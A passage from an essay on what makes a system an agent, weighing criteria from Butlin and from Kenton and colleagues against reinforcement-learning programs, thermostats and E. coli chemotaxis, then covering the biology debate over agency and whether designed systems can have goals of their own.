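After the first round, the left door has the higher estimate, because the right door earned no points and the lever's estimate was still 0 when the robot entered the room. In the second round, the error for the right door is 0 + 2 − 0 = 2, so its estimate rises to 1 and overtakes the left door's 0.75. The right door itself has still earned no points, but the program has passed credit back to it from the lever.

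When the rewards change, the estimate for the right door keeps rising at first, because the program's estimate for the lever is still 3.5. By the end of the fifth round, the left door has the higher estimate, and the preference has reversed without anyone editing the program. If a programmer had instead used supervised learning to train the robot to go right, it would have kept going right until someone changed the answers in its training data and retrained it.

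If the experimenter removed the room with the lever and attached a different reward to each door, the program would still learn which door gave the larger reward, and it would still switch doors if the rewards were swapped. Yet Butlin says that systems for solving such problems, which researchers call bandit problems after slot machines, are not generally agents, because their choices do not change the situation they face next. This seems too strict if the original idea was that an agent does things because of what they achieve. In the simpler setup, the program chooses the left door because that door has given larger rewards, even though it never has to choose one thing as a step towards another.

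Butlin also excludes programs that plan a route using a map their programmer supplied, because they do not learn. He excludes language models trained only to predict the next word for a different reason. When people use such a model, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but during training its outputs did not affect its later inputs, so it could not learn to exploit such effects. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models on long tasks in which earlier steps affect later ones. Butlin's reason for excluding models trained only on next-word prediction does not apply to these models.

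### Moving the cheese

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turned a similar idea into an experimental test. They propose that a system is an agent if it would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do, if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers cared more about low prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe blocks it as well as if it were trying to, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that methods like Orseau and colleagues' may mistake the rock for an agent, because they are based only on what a system actually does.

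Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. An experimenter can change either fact. If the cheese is usually on the left, with only a 0.1 chance of being on the right, the two figures swap and the mouse should choose left. If the cheese stays where it was but the ice now sends the mouse the wrong way three times out of four, it should also choose left, in order to slip right.

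The mouse has to be able to find out about the change, so the experimenter keeps the new arrangement for many trials and records what the mouse does once its behaviour has settled. Moving the cheese on a single trial, after the mouse has learned where it usually is, would test only whether the mouse could detect a trick.

To find out the mouse's goal, the experimenter cuts causal links between events. Suppose the mouse is now equally likely to get the cheese wherever it ends up. If it stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Suppose instead that its choice no longer affects where it ends up. If it then stops adapting to the location of the cheese, it had been adapting because of what its choice could achieve. A mouse that turned towards the smell of cheese by reflex might keep doing so even when turning no longer affected where it ended up.

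The thermostat fails this test because it would follow the same rule even if its actions had the opposite effect. Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing the heater with a device that cools the room. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the device on, the room gets colder, and the device stays on. *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online companion to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a related point about a thermostat whose thermometer is stuck at 67°F. The thermostat is not surprised, because it never predicted what the temperature would do.

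The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known that the device would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, though the thermostat alone is not. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But by the same reasoning, the payroll program is also part of an agent, since its programmers would have written it differently if tax law had been different. A device's derived goal explains its design, and the test correctly attributes that goal to the people who had it.

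The result also depends on how the experimenter models the system. If they leave the cheese out of the model, the test may identify the right-hand square as what the mouse wants for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the experimenter chooses, much as Abel and colleagues later argued about agency in general. They prove that their method gives the right answer only if, among other things, every agent always responds in the best possible way to each change, which a real mouse sometimes doesn't do.

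*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) takes the idea further by showing how to infer the structure of a system's surroundings from its choices. One of its algorithms varies the mix of two interventions to find the point at which the best choice changes. For example, suppose the experimenter puts the mouse's cheese on the left in a fraction *r* of the trials and leaves the others alone. The cheese is then on the right in 0.9 × (1 − *r*) of all trials, which falls below one half when *r* passes about 0.44. An experimenter who saw an ideal mouse switch sides at that point could work out the 0.9. If a system adapts correctly to enough changes like this, its choices must reflect a good deal about what causes what.

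### When the learning stops

Engineers often train a program by reinforcement until it performs well and then turn off its learning. Suppose they do this to the two-door program after the third round, when it ranks the right-hand door higher, and then swap the rewards. When it makes its own choices, it will pick the right-hand door every time and collect 1 point instead of 4.

Butlin would still call the program an agent. He thinks an output is an action if it has the right kind of history, and the program goes right because going right led to more reward. He therefore thinks such programs become agents gradually, as learning explains more and more of what they do. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, say that a frozen policy is generally not an agent, because it no longer adapts to changes in the effects of its actions, but that the system of training and policy together is one.

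Butlin's view has the awkward consequence that one of two identical programs could be an agent while the other is not. If engineers know how the frozen program behaves, they can use supervised learning to train a second program to behave the same way. Butlin says that the copy is not an agent, because its training was not sensitive to instrumental value. In principle the two programs could end up with exactly the same numbers inside them, so that no later experiment could tell them apart. He defends this by pointing out that AlexNet and DQN both do little reasoning when they produce an output, so the difference between their reasons shows only in their histories. Because he makes agency depend on history, he also accepts that an exact replica of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp would not be an agent at first.

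The frozen program's history explains well how it got its rule, but the program is now better described as just following a script. Its learned ranking of the doors is as fixed as the rules of a payroll program, even though no programmer wrote that ranking.

But freezing a program does not always stop it from adapting. A programmer could write a program that tries both doors, records the reward from each trip, uses the better door, and checks the other again every tenth trip. Its instructions never change, but it would switch doors after finding that the other had become more rewarding. The important question is whether results can still alter what the program does, and they can do so through a stored record just as they can through a change in its code.

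### A bacterium that never learned

The two-door program takes a few minutes to write, but Butlin would count it as an agent after a few rounds, and so would Kenton and colleagues. By Dretske's standard, *E. coli* is a weaker candidate for agency. It resembles the scarlet gilia, because nothing a bacterium has experienced explains why its sensors control its swimming as they do. If a chemist made a poison that affected those sensors exactly as a nutrient does, the bacterium would swim towards it, and if it survived, its genes would make it do so again.

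This need not count against the criteria. Butlin has not tested his proposal on biological cases, but he says it would gain some support if it classed most animals as agents and most other organisms as non-agents. Still, it is strange to count a few lines of code as an agent but not a bacterium looking for food.

One reply is to take the history of the bacterium's lineage into account. If the poison stayed long enough, bacteria that happened to avoid it would leave more descendants, and the inherited rule would change. *E. coli* together with its evolving population would then pass the test, just as a thermostat together with its designers would. Butlin also treats selection and learning as similar processes, since both preserve features that have the right effects. But he thinks a system gets goals, and not just parts with functions, only if the process uses information about how the system's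 outputs lead to later inputs and rewards.

Natural selection keeps no explicit record of this kind, but neither does Monte Carlo control, a method that Butlin accepts as sufficient for agency. A program that uses it plays many whole episodes and raises its estimate of a choice's value if high total reward tended to follow. Selection similarly responds to the number of offspring produced over a whole life, although it cannot give separate credit to each choice within that life.

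If selection does count, a defender of bacteria can reasonably say that the individual bacterium is an agent, and not only its lineage, even though the individual learned nothing. Engineers can copy a trained program onto a thousand machines, and it would be odd if the original were an agent and none of the copies were. *E. coli* reproduces by splitting in two, which connects it to its ancestors more closely than a copied file is connected to the original. So if a frozen copy counts because of its history, a bacterium should too. The scarlet gilia may then also have to count, and Dretske's comparison with an orchestra becomes less convincing, because an orchestra does not make its players, whereas a plant gets its structure from parents that survived partly because they had it.

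The other reply is that adjustment within a lifetime is enough, even if the organism's rules stay the same. *E. coli* tends to keep going when conditions are improving and to change direction when they are not. If something reversed the direction its swimming carried it, it would still tend to reach food, because it responds to whether conditions are improving, not to the direction it is pushing. A thermostat connected to a cooling device has no such ability. This difference is real whether or not reports of memory and anticipation in single cells are correct.

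This difference is also easy to remove. A programmer could add a rule that reverses the thermostat's switch if the room's temperature has been moving away from the set point for ten minutes. The improved thermostat would then cope with a heater that cools the room, just as *E. coli* copes with swimming backwards. Both would still pursue the same target if reaching it became harmful. So anyone who counts the bacterium as an agent for this reason must also count the improved thermostat as one.

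### Verdicts on the seven cases

Whether each of the seven systems meets Dretske's and Butlin's criteria depends on whether it has learned from what its actions achieved. *Discovering Agents* instead tests whether a system would adapt if its actions achieved something else. The answers below are for each system alone, without its designers or ancestors.

| System | Has it learned from results? | Would it adapt to different results? |
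|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | No |
| Hand-written chess program | No | Only if someone changes its model of the game |
| Program that learns by reinforcement | Yes | Yes, until someone freezes it |
| Digger wasp | Yes, in some of her behaviour | Sometimes |
| *Paramecium* | No, unless single cells can learn | Only within fixed rules |
| *E. coli* | No, unless single cells can learn | Only within fixed rules |

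The digger wasp is a mixed case because she inherits much of her hunting routine but has to learn where she dug her burrow. Some wasps also stopped inspecting the burrow after an experimenter moved their prey several times, but others never stopped.

Dennett treated the chess program as a clear case of an agent, but Dretske and Butlin would exclude it because it does not learn. The counterfactual test is harder to apply to it. If the rules of chess changed so that the aim was to lose one's king, the program would keep trying to win in the old way. But a programmer could reverse the sign of its scoring formula, and its search would then find good moves for the new game. Whether the program itself has adapted depends on whether this edit counts as telling it about the change or as rebuilding it.

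## How does a bacterium find food, and does calling it an agent explain anything more?

*E. coli* reaches food without steering towards it. The cell has about six thin, coiled filaments called flagella, each with a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell along a gently curving path, called a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles more or less on the spot before setting off in a new, largely random direction.

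Howard Berg and Douglas Brown measured this in 1972 with a microscope that automatically followed single swimming cells. Lecuit's lecture *Cellular Motility* reproduces one of their tracks, in which a normal cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds. Its average speed was 21.2 micrometres a second, or about ten body lengths a second. A mutant that could not perform chemotaxis swam for 7.2 seconds in a single run.

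*A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988) gives the average run as about a second and the average tumble as about a tenth of a second. Runs that take the cell towards more of an attractive chemical tend to last longer. Berg called *E. coli* an optimist because runs in the wrong direction are still about as long as usual.

Even a bacterium that has found the right direction soon loses it, because water molecules constantly jostle the cell and can turn it by as much as 90 degrees within ten seconds.

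### Comparing now with a few seconds ago

To prolong the runs that lead toward food, the cell has to detect whether the concentration is rising. The cell is so short that the concentrations at its two ends barely differ, so comparing them would be unreliable. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calculated that bacteria respond strongly to gradients in which the two ends differ by only one part in 10,000. At a low concentration, a small volume of water near one end might contain 60 molecules of the chemical, and chance alone would make that number vary by about 8. Berg adds that a swimming cell always meets more molecules in front than behind, so if it compared its two ends, the concentration would seem to rise whichever way it swam.

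A bacterium could instead compare the present with the past. Macnab and Koshland tested this in *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, with a device that mixed bacteria into a new solution in about a fifth of a second. The solution was uniform by the time they observed the bacteria, so the concentration was the same at both ends of each cell. Bacteria moved from a solution without serine, an amino acid that attracts them, to one with 0.76 millimolar swam unusually smoothly, with few tumbles. Those moved from 1 millimolar to 0.24 millimolar tumbled constantly. Two observers who did not know which change had occurred each identified it correctly in all 15 test cases.

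Both effects wore off. The bacteria that tumbled were swimming normally again after 12 seconds, while smooth swimming sometimes lasted up to five minutes. Macnab and Koshland concluded that bacteria have a rudimentary memory, in the sense that they keep and use information about the past.

Later experiments measured how far back this memory goes. Berg's group stuck *E. coli* to glass by a single flagellum, so that the motor turned the whole cell. They then gave the cell a very brief pulse of aspartate, another attractive amino acid. For about a second, the motor was more likely than usual to turn anticlockwise, which in a free cell would prolong a run. For the next three seconds it was less likely to, and the two effects were equal in total size. Berg inferred that a cell in effect takes the average concentration it sensed over the last second and subtracts the average over the three seconds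 before that.

For example, if the concentration in four successive seconds is 10, 11, 12 and 13, the latest value is 2 higher than the average of the earlier three, which is 11, so the run is likely to continue. If the concentration stays at 13, or at 1,000, the difference is zero. A cell travels up to 80 micrometres in four seconds, about 40 times its own length, so the difference in concentration along its path is much larger than the difference between its ends.

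Berg argued that the cell can usefully average the latest concentrations for only about one second. Over a much shorter time, random variation in the number of molecules would obscure the signal. If the cell averaged for much longer, it could tumble several times before it finished, and the result would apply to a direction it was no longer travelling in.

Not all bacteria have to work this way. *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients*, a 2024 study, found that cells crawling slowly over a surface can compare concentrations across their own length.

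### From receptor to motor

*E. coli* makes this comparison using a fast mechanism and a slow one. The fast one begins with receptors, proteins in the cell's membrane that bind particular chemicals. An enzyme called CheA is attached to these receptors. When little attractant is bound, CheA is active and adds phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY. CheY with a phosphate drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, which makes the cell tumble. Another protein, CheZ, soon removes the phosphate. When attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the run continues. This response takes about a fifth of a second.

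Two further enzymes make up the slow part. CheR adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and CheB removes them. The more methyl groups a receptor carries, the more active CheA becomes, which counteracts the effect of the attractant. Adding and removing methyl groups takes seconds, so their number reflects the concentration a little while ago, while the amount of bound attractant reflects the current concentration. This chemical record on the receptors is the cell's memory. In mutants without CheR and CheB, a pulse of aspartate has the first effect but not the second.

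After a change in concentration, a normal cell's rate of tumbling returns almost exactly to what it was, a property called exact adaptation. Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler explained in 1997, in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, how it can happen without any fine tuning. Suppose that CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate *r*, and that CheB removes them only from active receptors, at a rate *b* times the share *A* that are active. Then

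change in methyl groups per second = *r* − *bA*.

The number of methyl groups stops changing only when *A* = *r*/*b*, a level that does not depend on the concentration of attractant. If *r* is 3 and *b* is 10, the cell settles at *A* = 0.3. If a burst of attractant pushes *A* down to 0.1, CheR still adds 3 methyl groups a second but CheB now removes only 1, so methyl groups accumulate and activity climbs until it is back at 0.3. If the cell had twice as much CheR, activity would settle at 0.6 instead, but it would still return exactly to that level after a burst of attractant.

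Uri Alon, Michael Surette and colleagues tested this in 1999, in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*. They altered cells to make between about half and fifty times the normal amount of CheR, then added aspartate. As the model predicted, how often the cells tumbled and how long they took to adapt depended on the amount of CheR, but the cells always returned to almost exactly their original tumbling rate.

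Engineers use the same kind of feedback in cruise control, to bring a car back to its chosen speed on a hill. The bacterium's feedback keeps the activity of its receptors steady, but has no target level for its supply of food. Because the cell adapts exactly, it swims the same way in a rich, uniform broth as in a poor one. Macnab and Koshland found no real difference in speed between bacteria in no serine, 0.01 millimolar serine and 1 millimolar serine, as long as the concentration stayed constant.

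### A few lines of code

A small difference in run length is enough to move a bacterium towards food. For example, a bacterium in a narrow tube with more food at the right-hand end might swim at 20 micrometres a second. Its runs to the right last 1.2 seconds on average and its runs to the left 0.9 seconds, which is about normal. Each run ends in a 0.1-second tumble, after which the cell is equally likely to go either way.

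An average run to the right covers 24 micrometres and an average run to the left covers 18. One run each way leaves the cell 6 micrometres further to the right and takes 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.3 seconds. The cell therefore drifts towards the food at 6 ÷ 2.3, or about 2.6 micrometres a second. That is only 13 per cent of its swimming speed, but it adds up to about 9 millimetres in an hour.

Berg described a simulation that does the same in three dimensions. It needs little more than the following rules, which a computer applies every hundredth of a second:

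- Subtract the average concentration over the previous three seconds from the average over the last second.
- If the cell is running, make it tumble with a probability of 1 in 100, or less if the difference is positive.
- If the cell is tumbling, start a run in a new direction with a probability of 1 in 10.

The simulation also turned the cell slightly at every step, to represent the jostling of the water. Over ten minutes, 100 simulated cells drifted at an average of 1.7 micrometres a second. Berg wrote that the tracks on the screen gave the impression of a bloodhound following a scent, and he suggested that one might call the signal that controls tumbling "happiness". Biologists have since written programs that include much more of the chemistry. *Dependence of Bacterial Chemotaxis on Gradient Shape and Adaptation Rate* (Vladimirov, Løvdok and colleagues, 2008) describes one of these, RapidCell,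 which models the receptors and their methylation but needs little enough computation to simulate whole populations.

*E. coli* could still be an agent despite all this. Someone who knew enough about a fox could presumably write a program that moved like one, though it would be far longer. The program for *E. coli* also leaves out almost everything else the bacterium does, such as making its own receptors and staying alive.

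The program shows that simple rules can produce this behaviour even if none of them refer to food, where the food is, or which way the cell is facing. Seeing a bacterium reach a drop of sugar therefore gives us no reason yet to suppose that anything inside it represents any of these.

The rules also predict what happens when an experimenter interferes. In 1974 Brown and Berg put *E. coli* in a solution in which an enzyme steadily produced an attractant everywhere at once. No direction led to more attractant, but the runs became longer whichever way the cells were swimming. This is what we would expect if a cell keeps going while the concentration is rising, but "it swims towards food" does not predict it. Orseau and colleagues proposed comparing a description of a system by its goal with a description of it as a device. For chemotaxis, the device description would probably do better, because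 it is about as short and is right in more cases.

### Attraction to useless chemicals

Julius Adler's *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969) tested whether bacteria are attracted to chemicals because of the energy they get from them, which was a natural assumption before anyone knew the mechanism. Adler put the open end of a fine glass tube containing a chemical into a suspension of *E. coli*, waited about an hour and counted the bacteria that had swum in.

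In Adler's experiments, *E. coli* swam towards fucose, a sugar that resembles galactose, although they could not use it. Mutants that could no longer use galactose still swam towards it. Glycerol did not attract the bacteria, although they can live on it, and other mutants used galactose normally but no longer swam towards it. Adler concluded that the cells detect the chemicals themselves, not any benefit from them, and he found evidence of at least five kinds of receptor.

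This result is a real example of what had been only a thought experiment, in which a poison affects a bacterium's sensors as a nutrient does. The bacterium follows fucose even when doing so brings no benefit. People do something similar when they put sweetener in their coffee, so the result does not rule out a goal. But if the swimming cell has a goal, "more of what my receptors bind" describes it better than "food". Other bacteria, and *E. coli* itself in some conditions, also respond to changes in their own energy supply, which is closer to following what benefits them.

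### Cells that prepare for what comes next

*E. coli* seems to anticipate some changes in its surroundings. When a mammal swallows the bacterium, the bacterium first encounters warmth and then, further down the gut, a lack of oxygen. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, measured the activity of its genes after a rise in temperature and after a fall in oxygen. The two patterns were very similar. Warmth alone made the cells reduce the activity of genes for using oxygen, although oxygen was still plentiful.

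The team then grew bacteria with the order reversed, so that oxygen rose after temperature. In fewer than 100 generations, the link between the two responses had weakened considerably. This suggests that the link existed because of the order of events in the gut and was not an unavoidable side effect of heat.

*Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (Mitchell, Romano and colleagues, 2009) reports a similar case. In the gut, *E. coli* usually meets the sugar lactose before maltose. Cells given lactose also began to switch on their genes for using maltose, but cells given maltose did not switch on those for lactose. After about 500 generations with lactose and no maltose, the bacteria had largely lost the early response.

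Tagkopoulos and colleagues compared their result to associative learning, as when a dog comes to expect food at the sound of a bell. A dog can learn and unlearn this within its own life, but no single cell in the experiment changed its response. The population changed because cells with a weaker link between warmth and the low-oxygen response left more descendants. An individual bacterium follows the rule "if warm, prepare for low oxygen", and would do so even on a warm laboratory bench, where oxygen is plentiful.

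### Stentor and the plastic beads

*Stentor roeselii* is a better candidate for flexible behaviour in a single cell. It is a trumpet-shaped pond organism that attaches to algae and draws food into its mouth with a ring of beating hairs. In 1906 the biologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that when he squirted irritating particles at it, it bent away, then reversed the beat of its hairs to drive the particles off, then contracted, and finally let go and swam off. Researchers in the 1960s failed to reproduce this, but they used a different species that swims far more readily.

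In *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019) repeated the experiment with the right species. They directed tiny plastic beads at the cells through a fine pipette and filmed the responses. Individual cells varied widely, and many left out a step. But across all the recordings, the order was much as Jennings had described. Bending and reversing the hairs usually came before contraction, and contraction before letting go.

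The same stimulus therefore has different effects depending on what the cell has already done. *Stentor* does more than *E. coli* does when it swims, because it goes from responses that barely interrupt its feeding to one that makes it lose its place. An observer would naturally say that it gives up on responses that are not working.

One result counts against that description. Once a cell had begun to contract, whether it contracted again or let go was consistent with a fair coin toss. A creature losing patience should become more likely to leave with each failure, but the cells did not. A short program with a fixed order of responses and a coin toss could produce the whole sequence, as with the simulated wasp that counts her inspections. But nobody yet knows the mechanism in *Stentor* as they do in *E. coli*, so the program is only a guess about how the cell works.

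### Can a single cell learn?

Dexter and colleagues did not claim that *Stentor* had learned anything. The classic evidence for learning in a single cell comes from the psychologist Beatrice Gelber. In the 1950s she repeatedly lowered a platinum wire into a dish of *Paramecium*, coating it every third time with bacteria, which *Paramecium* eats. After 40 trials, more cells gathered on the clean wire than in dishes without this training. A critic, Donald Jensen, replied that the training had left bacteria in that part of the dish and that the cells had simply stayed near the food.

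Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) reviewed this dispute in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* and argued that scientists had dismissed Gelber's work too quickly. They called for new experiments, which is reasonable because few people have tried to repeat the old results.

Newer evidence also comes from other cells. *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (De la Fuente et al., 2019) studied amoebae that normally crawl towards the negative side of an electric field. With the field on, the researchers put an attractive chemical on the positive side for 30 minutes. Afterwards, in the field without the chemical, most of the amoebae crawled towards the positive side for a while. *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells* (Kukushkin et al., 2024) tested human kidney and nerve-tumour cells with pulses of chemicals that imitate the signals involved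 in memory. Four three-minute pulses, ten minutes apart, switched on a marker gene more strongly and for longer than one twelve-minute pulse, much as spaced study works better than cramming.

The amoeba result is more important for agency, because it concerns what a free-living organism does. If other laboratories replicate it, some single cells can change their responses because of what happens to them. It would still not show that they learn from the results of their own actions, which Butlin requires of an agent, because the experimenters moved the chemical regardless of what the amoebae did. Gelber's result would come closer to showing this, since a *Paramecium* that swam to the wire did get food. None of this work concerns *E. coli*, whose methyl groups keep a record of the last few seconds that doesn't change how it responds to what comes next.

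### The dispute over agency in biology

Two kinds of explanation account for most of this behaviour. A mechanism explains how a cell comes to tumble, and natural selection explains why cells have such a mechanism. In *Bridging the explanatory gaps*, Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh (2021) argue that biology needs something more, because gene-focused approaches have not fully explained how organisms get their form, what they inherit or where new traits come from. They think biologists could fill these gaps by taking agency into account. They define agency as "the capacity of a system to participate in its own persistence, maintenance and function" by regulating itself in response to its conditions, and they say it requires neither intention nor consciousness.

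They also argue that a part of an organism often does different things depending on the state of the whole, so explaining what the part does requires describing the whole.

James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne disagree with nearly all of this. In *Biological agency* (2025), they answer that when a part depends on its surroundings, biologists include the surroundings in the mechanism. For example, the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane opens and closes the channels in it, and the channels alter the voltage. The state of the whole cell affects its parts, but physiologists explain this by ordinary cause and effect, and nobody thinks the voltage is an agent.

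DiFrisco and Gawne also criticise the definition of a goal as a state that a system reliably tends to reach through adaptive responses. Animals and plants reliably tend to die, but death is not their goal. If the word "adaptive" is meant to exclude death, they ask how anyone can tell which responses are adaptive without looking at natural selection. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they bleed internally and die soon afterwards. This looks self-destructive, and we could only tell that it is an adaptation by counting their offspring. They conclude that in organisms without complex nervous systems, goal-directedness is nothing more than adaptation.

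Their main complaint is that the concept of agency has produced no research programme. Saying that a wound heals because the organism is an agent does not let us predict when healing will fail. Experimenters also cannot remove the agency and leave everything else in place. They can only change particular parts or properties, and the result is an ordinary mechanistic finding.

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that agency is something for mechanisms to explain, and that its critics are wrong to treat it as a rival to them. He agrees that agency arises from molecules, development and evolution, and that some of its supporters have claimed too much. But he argues that melting is real even though it consists entirely of molecular behaviour, and that nobody asks what the word "photosynthesis" explains beyond the chemistry. Ball adds that adaptation explains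 why foxes chase hares, but not why a particular hare turned left. In his view, organisms came to have goals through natural selection, which does not make those goals unnecessary.

### Where they really disagree

None of them believes in a special life force. Sultan said in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) that there was nothing "spooky" in her proposal and that agency is the physical outcome of natural processes. No one denies that bacterial behaviour tends towards certain outcomes, or that natural selection did much to shape it.

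Ball's disagreement with DiFrisco and Gawne is partly about words. Ball says that selection produces goal-directedness, while DiFrisco and Gawne say that goal-directedness is adaptation. Ball has the stronger argument here, because a polar bear's white fur is also an adaptation, but it does not return to an outcome after a disturbance as a swimming bacterium does. Biologists need a term other than "adaptation" for this difference. "Feedback" might do, and DiFrisco and Gawne are willing to use it.

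Ball goes too far, however, when he says that adaptation as such predicts nothing. If *E. coli* prepares for maltose because doing so was useful in the past, the response should fade when maltose stops coming, and it did.

A more substantial conflict is over whether mechanism and selection together leave anything unexplained. If Sultan and colleagues mean only that genes are not enough, DiFrisco and Gawne agree, since their own mechanisms include tissues, voltages and surroundings. If Sultan and colleagues mean that no mechanism, however broad, would be enough, the two sides contradict each other, and Ball agrees with DiFrisco and Gawne. Chemotaxis does not support the stronger claim, because Berg's rules and the chemistry behind them leave some things to chance but nothing for agency to explain.

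Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a middle position. They hold that mechanistic explanations could in principle replace every explanation that mentions a goal, but that goals are a useful shorthand and can suggest what to test. They warn that the shorthand can also mislead. For example, biologists once thought worker bees existed to serve the queen, and so missed how far the workers collectively control her.

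The history of research on *E. coli* fits this view well. The idea that bacteria seek food suggested that their attraction to a chemical should depend on how much it benefits them. Adler's experiments showed that it does not, and biologists went on to look for receptors. Thinking about goals was useful at the start, but anyone who took the goal as the explanation would have missed the answer.

The two sides disagree about whether a general concept of agency will help biologists discover anything. So far DiFrisco and Gawne, who doubt it will, have the stronger case. Ball's comparison with photosynthesis is a fair defence of agency as a real phenomenon, but a plant physiologist can measure how fast a leaf photosynthesises, while nobody has an agreed way to measure how much agency a bacterium has. The essay in Quanta Magazine, though sympathetic to agency, says that no proper theory of it exists.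 It quotes Henry Potter, who works on such a theory, as saying that the best way forward is to develop measures of agency's different dimensions.

Such a measure for single cells might count the kinds of information a cell combines before it acts, or assess how much its past changes its response. *Stentor* would presumably score higher than *E. coli*. The scores might also predict something that biologists had not used to calculate them, such as which species cope best with surroundings their ancestors never met. If so, biologists would have learned something by treating cells as agents that they had not learned by studying each species' mechanism and history separately.

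## Can a designed or evolved system have goals of its own?

Biologists can explain how *E. coli* reaches food and still disagree about whose goal the food is. Many people think the bacterium has an advantage over any program here, because nobody made it for anything. Their reasoning, which one might call the designer argument, goes like this:

1. A program's maker gave it whatever goals it has, to serve the maker's own purposes or a user's.
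2. A goal that someone gave a system in this way belongs to that person, not to the system.
3. Nobody gave a bacterium its goals.
4. Goals that nobody gave a system are its own.
5. A system acts for itself if, and only if, it acts on goals of its own.

This argument implies that the wasp, *Paramecium* and *E. coli* act for themselves, while the payroll program, the thermostat, the chess program and the reinforcement learner do not. Fulda makes the same distinction in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*. He calls the goals of thermostats and guided missiles derivative because their design fixes those goals from outside, and he reserves the word "agent" for natural systems that determine their own goals.

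The argument that a bacterium's goals are its own because nobody designed it assumes that the bacterium has goals. The lack of a designer can show at most that a goal isn't somebody else's. Nobody designed a river's course either, but that doesn't mean the river has a goal of reaching the sea.

### Who benefits from a machine

In *Organisms*, the philosopher Daniel Nicholson (2013) gives the fullest version of the contrast, although he relies on designers less than one might expect. He calls a machine extrinsically purposive because it works towards an end outside itself, such as its user's comfort, and an organism intrinsically purposive because its activity serves to maintain the organism. In an example he borrows from Peter McLaughlin, the pump in an air conditioner circulates coolant, which helps the air conditioner work, which is good for its owner. An elephant's heart pumps blood, which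 is good for the elephant, and the chain stops there. On this view, air conditioners and hearts have functions, but elephants don't, because they serve no further end.

Nicholson thinks behaviour is only evidence of purpose, even when a thermostat or a homing torpedo behaves as if it had a purpose of its own. In the eighteenth century the engineer Vaucanson built a mechanical duck that ate grain and later excreted, and it influenced French debates about digestion. An examination after his death showed that the droppings did not come from the grain and that someone had loaded them into the duck before each show. Nicholson focuses instead on how a system is organised. A thermostat still exists when switched off, whereas an organism that stops working falls apart.

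He does not think a system's origin settles the question, and said in an interview with Jain (2016), *Organisms or Machines?*, that "the question of origins is not that important". If biologists built a living cell from scratch, and it produced and repaired itself as other cells do, he would say that it acted on its own behalf. He therefore rejects the second premise of the designer argument, at least as a general rule, and asks instead whose interests a system's activity serves.

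Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) argue in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* that a machine's apparent agency reflects the agency of the people who created it. They also ask whether an AI system or its creator would judge if the system's action had succeeded. In their view, only cells can have minimal agency, and viruses lack it because they can do nothing without a host cell. They add that organisms come from earlier organisms, and that an organism's activity depends on the particular materials it is made of, whereas software can move from one computer to another.

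The question of who judges success is hard to answer for bacteria too. When *E. coli* swims towards fucose, a sugar it cannot use, nothing in the cell registers a mistake. Even if success for a bacterium is simply whatever keeps it alive, and nobody has to judge it, that does not distinguish it from a torpedo, which hits or misses its target whether or not anyone is watching. The difference must be that the bacterium's success is good for the bacterium, which is Nicholson's point and has nothing to do with who made it. Soto and Sonnenschein also require an agent to anticipate outcomes and choose among options, which is a demanding standard for *E. coli*.

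### A coin detector goes to Panama

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the way a thought or a sign can be about something, as a desire for coffee is about coffee. Many hold that human thoughts have original intentionality, while a shopping list has only derived intentionality, because it is about milk only as long as people use it that way. Goals can be called derived in the same sense. Daniel Dennett attacked the whole distinction between original and derived in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987).

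Dennett began with an American drinks machine that contains a device for testing coins. When someone inserts a quarter, the device enters a state that Dennett called Q and accepts the coin. Sometimes a worthless metal disc also puts the device into state Q, and people say that the device has made a mistake. Nothing in the device makes it a detector of quarters rather than a detector of quarters and certain metal discs. Accepting the disc counts as a mistake only because the machine's designers and owners want quarters.

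Now suppose that someone ships the device to Panama. American mints struck Panama's 1966 to 1984 quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines could not distinguish the two coins. If the local Pepsi company chooses the device because it can detect quarter-balboas, then state Q means "quarter-balboa" and an American quarter now counts as the worthless disc, although nothing inside the device has changed. Dennett thought that if the device had reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a local coin would have meant nothing, but later ones would have meant something once people noticed that it was useful and began using it for that purpose.

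Dennett's opponents could accept all this. He reports that the philosopher Jerry Fodor dismissed the example as irrelevant because Fodor agreed with another philosopher, John Searle, that artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett intended his next example to make that position harder to defend.

### The robot and the sleeper

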